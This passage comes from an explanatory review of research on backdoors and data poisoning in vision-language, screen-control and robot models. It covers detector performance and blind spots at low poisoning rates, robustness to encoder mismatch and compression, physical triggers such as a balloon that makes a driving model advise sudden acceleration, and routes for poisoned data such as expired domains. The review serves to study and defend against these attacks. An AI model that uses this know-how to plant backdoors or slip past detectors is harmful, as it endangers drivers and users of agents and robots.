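With 30 poisoned samples, CleanSight still flagged 97% to 100% of the triggered inputs, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 2.7% of tests. The false positive rate was between 1% and 7%, with no clear trend as the share of poisoned data fell. Wherever a backdoor formed, it evidently drew enough of the model's attention to the trigger for CleanSight to detect the attack.

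With 300 poisoned samples, the ISSBA attack succeeded in only 37.1% of tests, yet CleanSight flagged every triggered input. At least 60% of those inputs must have shifted the model's attention without producing the planted sentence. The attention shift thus seems to be a more sensitive sign of a backdoor than the planted behaviour, so a defender could notice a weak backdoor before it does much damage.

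These figures cover backdoors with image triggers. The evidence on Shadowcast comes from EntropyScan, which Ge and colleagues tested at eight poisoning rates, with four models at each. The percentages correspond to the numbers of poisoned samples that Xu and colleagues added to 3,500 clean ones.

| Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | Attack success | EntropyScan's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14% | 16.2% | 0.766 |
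| 10 | 0.28% | 21.9% | 0.773 |
| 20 | 0.57% | 48.8% | 0.836 |
| 30 | 0.86% | 73.4% | 0.883 |
| 50 | 1.42% | 81.4% | 0.914 |
| 100 | 2.85% | 88.3% | 0.930 |
| 150 | 4.28% | 95.2% | 1.000 |
| 200 | 5.71% | 94.5% | 1.000 |

Here the signal weakens as the share of poisoned data falls, and the averages for 5 and 10 samples are below EntropyScan's threshold of 0.8. But the attack weakens too, and Ge and colleagues conclude that their method works best when the attack is most dangerous.

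That is broadly fair, and the models it misses may be even less dangerous than the table suggests. The success rates are averages over four tasks. On one of these, the video-game task, an unpoisoned model had already given the attacker's answer about half the time. If the same was true here, this task alone would add 12.5 percentage points to the average without any attack, and most of the 16.2% success rate with five samples could be unrelated to the poison.

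The results for 20 samples, in the middle of the table, are less comforting. The attack succeeded almost half the time, and the average AUC was only just above the threshold, so some of the four models may well have scored below it. An attacker who is satisfied with a wrong answer about half the time could aim for around this many samples.

It is also unclear how much of the signal at the lowest poisoning rates comes from the poison, since ordinary fine-tuning can raise the AUC too. Ge and colleagues don't report the average AUC for their clean models. If it is around 0.75, the models with five poisoned samples are almost impossible to tell from clean ones.

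Another of their results is hard to explain. EntropyScan detected every model poisoned with ImgTrojan or VL-Trojan and flagged none of the matching clean ones, yet they state that the poisoning rates in their experiments started at 0.01%. That would be less than one sample in Shadowcast's training set of about 3,400, so the figure must refer to ImgTrojan, with about 9,200 training samples, or VL-Trojan, with about 23,100, where it means one or two poisoned samples. It would be remarkable if so few samples changed a model's attention to ordinary pictures so clearly, when five or ten Shadowcast samples hardly did. Without the success rates for those models, it is difficult to know what the detector responded to.

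### Why rare poison means more false alarms

Filters that search the training data have a different problem with rare poison, and it arises even if the signal stays exactly as strong. Imagine a filter that catches 97% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones. If $r$ is the poisoning rate as a share of the whole set, the filter's precision is

$$\frac{0.97\,r}{0.97\,r + 0.04\,(1-r)}$$

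For a dataset of 20,000 samples, this gives:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Precision | Poisoned samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,940 of 2,000 | 720 of 18,000 | 73% | 60 |
| 1% | 194 of 200 | 792 of 19,800 | 20% | 6 |
| 0.2% | 39 of 40 | 798 of 19,960 | 5% | 1 |

The filter performs equally well in all three rows. Precision falls only because there are fewer poisoned samples to find, while the number of false alarms stays nearly constant. Half of the samples it flags are poisoned at a poisoning rate of about 4%, and most are clean at lower rates.

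A detector's published precision applies only to the poisoning rate used in the experiment. *Believe Your Eyes* detected a checkerboard patch with 80% precision when 10% of the 6,218 training samples were poisoned. At a 1% poisoning rate, with the same true and false positive rates, it would have flagged about 59 poisoned samples and 163 clean ones, and its precision would have been 27%. For the black square in the centre, where it made very few mistakes, precision would have fallen only from 99% to about 88%. When few samples are poisoned, a low false positive rate matters more than a slightly higher recall.

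Reviewers would read about five flagged samples for each poisoned one when 1% of the data is poisoned, and more than 20 when 0.2% is. They may also stop looking carefully if most of the samples they see are harmless.

Rare poison is easier to handle for a developer who deletes everything the filter flags. The developer loses about 4% of the clean data whatever the poisoning rate, but fewer poisoned samples remain when there were fewer to begin with. With 10% poison, the filter misses 60 samples, more than the 50 that Shadowcast needed to succeed most of the time. With 1%, it misses six, and five to ten samples had little effect in the tests of Shadowcast. A filter with mediocre precision might therefore still stop the attack, assuming that the missed samples are no more potent than the rest. An attacker who knows the filter would try to make them more potent.

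The same calculation applies to CleanSight, but its precision depends on the share of users' pictures that contain the trigger, which could be tiny even if half of the training data were poisoned.

### What happens to methods that look for two groups?

Some filters sort the training samples into two groups and treat one as poisoned. A low share of poisoned samples could also make these filters split the data in the wrong place.

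Take a simple method that gives each sample a score and chooses the two groups with the least variation inside them. Let a share $r$ of the samples be poisoned, with an average score that differs from the clean average by $\Delta$. Separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones removes this much of the variance:

$$r(1-r)\,\Delta^2$$

The method could instead cut the clean samples down the middle. If their scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, this removes at least $0.63\,\sigma^2$. The correct split can win only if it removes more, which requires

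$$\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{0.63}{r(1-r)}}$$

With 10% poison, the averages of the clean and poisoned samples have to be at least 2.6 standard deviations apart to separate the two groups. With 1%, they have to be at least 8 standard deviations apart. A signal that easily separates the groups at 10% may therefore be useless at 1%, even though the poisoned samples look just as unusual.

*Believe Your Eyes* should be less vulnerable, because it fits two bell curves that can differ in size. Its test for choosing layers doesn't depend directly on how many samples each curve contains, but the fit does. At 1% poison, only about 62 of the 6,218 samples would shape the second curve. If a slightly larger number of clean pictures had unusually concentrated attention, as photographs of a single small object might, the second curve could fit those instead. The filter might then remove the wrong samples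 or find no suitable layer. The paper's main results use data with 10% poison, so they don't rule this out.

The version of activation clustering that Ge and colleagues tested against Shadowcast compares two models, so its groups don't become unequal when the training data contain less poison. Its poor results therefore aren't evidence about this problem.

*Believe Your Eyes* can also find only what the model has learned from the suspect data. A model trained for two passes on data poisoned at 1% with the moving patch learns no backdoor for forced refusal, so the filter would have nothing to separate. If the developer concludes that the data are clean and trains the final model for five passes, the backdoor can still form.

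## Do the laboratory results carry over to real training pipelines?

Real pipelines can differ from experiments in more than the length of training. Most of the attacks described so far target open models of about 7 billion parameters and use a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of training examples, far fewer than large developers use. Researchers usually plant one behaviour at a time and often assume that the attacker knows the victim's vision encoder.

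Unrealistically high poisoning rates are common too. *TokenSwap* (2025), an attack that swaps the subject and object of a caption, poisons half of its 3,000 training pairs by default. *FreqDoor* (September 2026) poisons 40% of its data, and it attacks models from 2023 (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA).

Some of the tests described earlier use newer models, such as Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL, but these are open models from 2025. None of the studies described here poisons a leading commercial model of 2026.

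*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to a realistic scale, although it tests a different kind of attack, one meant to make a model reveal examples from its training data. The attacker chose 100 targets among 200,000 training samples and made 100 poisoned samples for each. On three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, the extraction rate rose from 1–7% to 98%, and validation accuracy didn't change. Data-level poisoning can therefore work in a larger fine-tuning set and with many targets at once. The attacker still needed 10,000 poisoned samples, or 5% of the original set.

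### Poison made with a different model

An attacker who uses Shadowcast without knowing the victim's encoder has to compute the pixel changes with a different encoder and hope they have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues tested this by altering pictures with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and adding them to LLaVA-1.5's training data. The three models have different vision encoders, projectors and language models. The attack was weaker but generally still worked. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because small changes that mislead one image model often mislead others too.

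Keeping the encoder secret is therefore not a reliable defence. Training the encoder might be a better one. LLaVA-1.5's encoder stayed frozen, so it encoded an altered photograph of Biden much like one of Trump throughout training. If a developer also trained the encoder on that photograph and its truthful text about Biden, the encoder might learn to distinguish the photograph from ones of Trump. Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

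The attack remained effective when the wording of the user's question changed. The test used three questions per task that hadn't appeared in training.

### Cropping and compression

Training pipelines often crop and resize images at random, and many images on the web are compressed as JPEGs, which discards fine detail. Either process could damage the small pixel changes that Shadowcast relies on.

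Random cropping and resizing during training didn't stop Shadowcast on any of the four tasks, even when the attacker hadn't prepared for it. Success rose when the attacker applied the same processing while computing the pixel changes. JPEG compression weakened the attack more, but when Xu and colleagues compressed all the training pictures, it remained effective on three of the four tasks. They raised its success in most cases by including an approximation of JPEG when they computed the changes.

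These experiments tested the unfamiliar encoder, the cropping and the compression separately. A photograph that a crawler collects from the web may go through all three, and the losses could add up.

### When the training pictures look different from the users' pictures

An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset can't be sure that its pictures resemble the ones people will later show the model. Liang and colleagues, who designed MABA, studied this problem in a CVPR 2025 paper. They used an image generator to redraw training pictures in an expressionist or realist style, poisoned 5% of the training data, and tested the models on ordinary photographs.

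The table shows how often each trigger made the open model OpenFlamingo answer "banana" for photographs from COCO.

| Trigger | Trained on expressionist pictures | Trained on realist pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Blended overlay | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| InputAware (pattern that varies with the picture) | 32.7% | 7.5% |
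| Dual-Key | 97.4% | 39.9% |

To compare triggers that differ in strength, Liang and colleagues use a score that amounts to

$$G = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{success after training on redrawn pictures}}{\text{success after training on ordinary pictures}}\right)$$

The patch lost about nine-tenths of its strength in these tests, scoring 0.08 and 0.14. The model's scores for captioning clean COCO photographs dropped far less, to about 83 instead of 87. Liang and colleagues suggest that the model fails to separate the patch from the style of the pictures around it. They conclude that triggers carry over best when they are distinctive and don't depend on a particular model or kind of picture.

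The patch kept a high success rate as long as at least a tenth of the training pictures were ordinary. This is bad news for a developer facing someone like the car dealer, because most of the marketplace's own photographs resemble those users will upload. The change of style is mainly a problem for attackers who supply the whole dataset. However, if some of the ordinary pictures in this test also contained the patch, the result is weaker evidence about an attacker whose poisoned pictures are all in an unusual style.

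Changes to the text mattered less. Rewriting the questions mainly weakened a trigger based on writing style, and longer or shorter answers usually made the attacks more successful.

MABA recovered much of the lost strength on two of the three models tested. Its image-only version averaged 0.80 on OpenFlamingo and Otter, where the patch averaged 0.16. On BLIP-2 it averaged only 0.24, while the patch scored 0.94 in one style and 0.01 in the other. The version with triggers in both image and text scored 1.00 on OpenFlamingo and Otter but about 0.16 on BLIP-2. Liang and colleagues report overall averages of 0.68 and 0.83 for the two versions, but their individual scores average 0.61 and 0.72. The blended overlay did better overall than either version, scoring at least 0.98 on every model, but it is easier to see.

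Differences between collections of ordinary photographs seem to weaken backdoors much less. Lyu and colleagues trained VLOOD's backdoor on one public dataset and tested it on another. The planted phrase appeared for at least 99.7% of triggered pictures in three captioning tests and for about 98% in two question-answering tests. Even a plain patch attack without VLOOD's extra loss terms succeeded on more than 99% of triggered pictures in the captioning tests.

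The mismatch between datasets affected the clean captions instead. On Flickr8k, the plain patch attack lowered the captioning score for clean pictures from 113.5 to 50.0, a drop that routine testing would reveal. VLOOD kept the score at 115.0. All these tests poisoned half of the training samples, so it is unclear whether a backdoor planted with far fewer poisoned samples would carry over as well.

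### A red balloon as the trigger

An attacker can't edit a car camera's image files, but can put an object in front of the camera. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which they used to give driving advice. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, used a traffic cone, balloon, football, rose or fire hydrant as the trigger, and the planted advice was to brake or accelerate suddenly.

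In this attack, the company that supplies the model tampers with its training. Ni and colleagues digitally added the objects to 3,000 photographs from a car's front camera and trained the models on these and 3,000 clean samples. On 1,000 new photographs edited in the same way, the attack succeeded 57% to 90% of the time, depending on the object, the advice and the model.

They also tested LLaVA-1.5 on real photographs of the objects, 100 of the balloon and 25 each of the cone and the football. Success ranged from 65% to 92%. The model advised sudden acceleration for 92% of the photographs of people holding a red balloon. A backdoor that responded only to traces of digital editing would not have worked on these photographs.

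Even a low rate of false activations is a problem for the attacker. In the main tests, the balloon model advised sudden acceleration for 1.1% of photographs without a balloon. At that rate, if a car asked for advice once a second, the model would advise sudden acceleration about every minute and a half on average. A company testing the car would be very likely to notice.

These tests used photographs and did not involve driving a car. In a real vehicle, the balloon would appear at changing distances, and other software would turn the model's advice into movement.

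### Models that operate screens

Some vision-language models operate a phone or computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. The VIBMA attack described earlier targets these models. *VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks a more basic skill, finding the button that matches a description. The poisoned model instead selects a small patch of noise, whatever the description says. An attacker could put such a patch in a profile picture or a product image. In one example, the patch made the model accept a website's cookies.

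Ye and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data that teach this skill. The attack succeeded in about 94% of tests on Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and accuracy on clean screenshots barely changed. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded nearly 90% of the time when training updated the vision encoder.

In one test, GPT-4o planned the actions and the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model located the buttons. The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on web pages but only 41.6% on desktop screens. Ye and colleagues think this is because the desktop screenshots were much larger. The model shrinks large images before processing them, which also alters the patch. In a separate test, the attack still worked well when they scaled images to between half and twice their size.

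A person watching the screen could notice a click in the wrong place, but people usually use agents so that they don't have to watch. A single wrong click may be enough to do harm.

### Robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. They learn from recorded demonstrations, which an attacker can poison. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make robots abandon their task and complete another whenever a certain object was in view.

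With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, simulated robots completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered tests, averaged over four models and four sets of tasks. The strongest earlier attack succeeded in 15.5% under the same conditions. The earlier attacks often got the robot to approach the trigger object but failed at later steps, such as releasing it or setting it down. They still made the robots fail the original task in most tests, so low success at the attacker's task doesn't mean a robot is safe.

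Huang and colleagues also used a real robot arm. They trained one model on four tasks, with 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations per task. The trigger was a blue cup, which the attacker wanted the arm to place on a plate. In 80 trials with the cup, the arm did this 46 times and failed the original task 72 times. The same model failed 32 of 80 trials without the cup, so the trigger probably didn't cause all 72 failures. The number of poisoned demonstrations isn't directly comparable with the sample counts for image attacks, because one demonstration contains many pictures and movements.

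The attacker in this study controls the training and uses the model's parameters to compute the trigger object's appearance. In one of the simulated settings, the full attack succeeded 86.4% of the time. The success rate fell to 20.4% when the object wasn't optimised, and to 68.8% when the attacker used simpler training on mixed clean and poisoned data. The object's design therefore mattered more than the special training method. An attacker who can only supply demonstrations might still do considerable damage, but would need a similar model to design the object.

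Other robot attacks use triggers that look normal. *BadVLA* (2025) used mugs and other common objects. *AttackVLA* (2025) combined an object with a phrase in the instruction, both in simulation and on physical robots. In *FlowHijack* (2026), the trigger can be the state of an object, such as an inverted cup or an open drawer. But people often leave drawers open, so they could often set off the attack by accident.

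*FlowHijack* reports that robot models often depend more on what they see than on small changes to the text. *BackdoorVLM* found the opposite for two-part triggers, where the models mostly learned the text. Results about which part of a trigger dominates may therefore not carry over from question-answering models to robot-control models.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Developers often train a model further on clean data after someone might have poisoned it, for instance to adapt it to their own product. The effect of this later training varied widely between experiments.

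Ni and colleagues reduced the success rate of their football trigger to nearly zero using 3,000 clean photographs from a car's rear camera. They consider this unrealistic for car companies that rely on other firms' models. That seems too pessimistic, since 3,000 examples is a small training set.

The backdoors Ye and colleagues planted were much more persistent. After clean fine-tuning on phone and web tasks, the attack on the larger model still succeeded in 86% to 98% of tests, or 50% to 83% if they had frozen the vision encoder during poisoning. In another test with a frozen encoder, clean data equal to 30% of the original training set cut the success rate from 80% to 40%. When the poisoning had changed the encoder, even clean data equal to 50% of the training set had little effect.

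The encoder may explain much of the difference between the two studies. LLaVA-1.5's encoder is normally frozen, so the driving backdoor was probably in the projector and language model, which the clean training updated. If so, companies that train their encoders on poisoned data could end up with backdoors that are harder to remove than those in most academic experiments.

The robot backdoor was also hard to remove. In the setting where it had succeeded 86.4% of the time, 5,000 steps of clean training reduced its success rate to 73.4%. Compressing the camera images as JPEGs reduced it to 75.2%. Both defenses also made the robot slightly worse at its normal tasks, so Huang and colleagues think part of the drop reflects clumsier movement rather than a weaker backdoor.

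### How poisoned samples could enter real data

Attackers have an unusually direct way to poison web datasets. Many of these datasets are lists of image addresses with captions, and every developer who uses a list downloads the pictures again. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues point out that some of the domains on these lists have expired. The paper found that an attacker could control a modest fraction of a dataset by buying expired domains and replacing their pictures.

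The buyer can change the picture but not the caption, which is already on the list. This is the situation a strictly clean-label attack such as CBV needs. It suits attacks that plant a refusal or an advertisement less well, because they have to rewrite the text. A developer could detect a replaced picture by comparing it with a fingerprint of the original file, if whoever compiled the list had recorded one.

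Attackers might also poison training data through comment sections and other public discussion spaces. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text posted there by an attacker survives crawling and filtering. The study concerns text-only language models. To poison a vision-language model in the same way, an attacker would need a site that accepts pictures and a crawler that keeps each picture with its text.

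Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so a few hundred samples make up a larger share of them. Ye and colleagues mention public repositories and malicious insiders as ways poisoned data could get in. A company that uses a commercial fine-tuning service uploads its own data, so anyone who helped collect or label those data is in the same position as the car dealer. None of the experiments described here used such a service, so they don't show whether a provider's checks would stop the poisoned samples.

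Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues also checked whether anyone was already exploiting expired domains in this way and found no sign of it. Their check covered only that route and is now almost four years old. The other studies described here used poison that the researchers planted themselves, and none documents an attack on a vision-language model in public use. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because if Shadowcast made a model misidentify a politician, most users would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.
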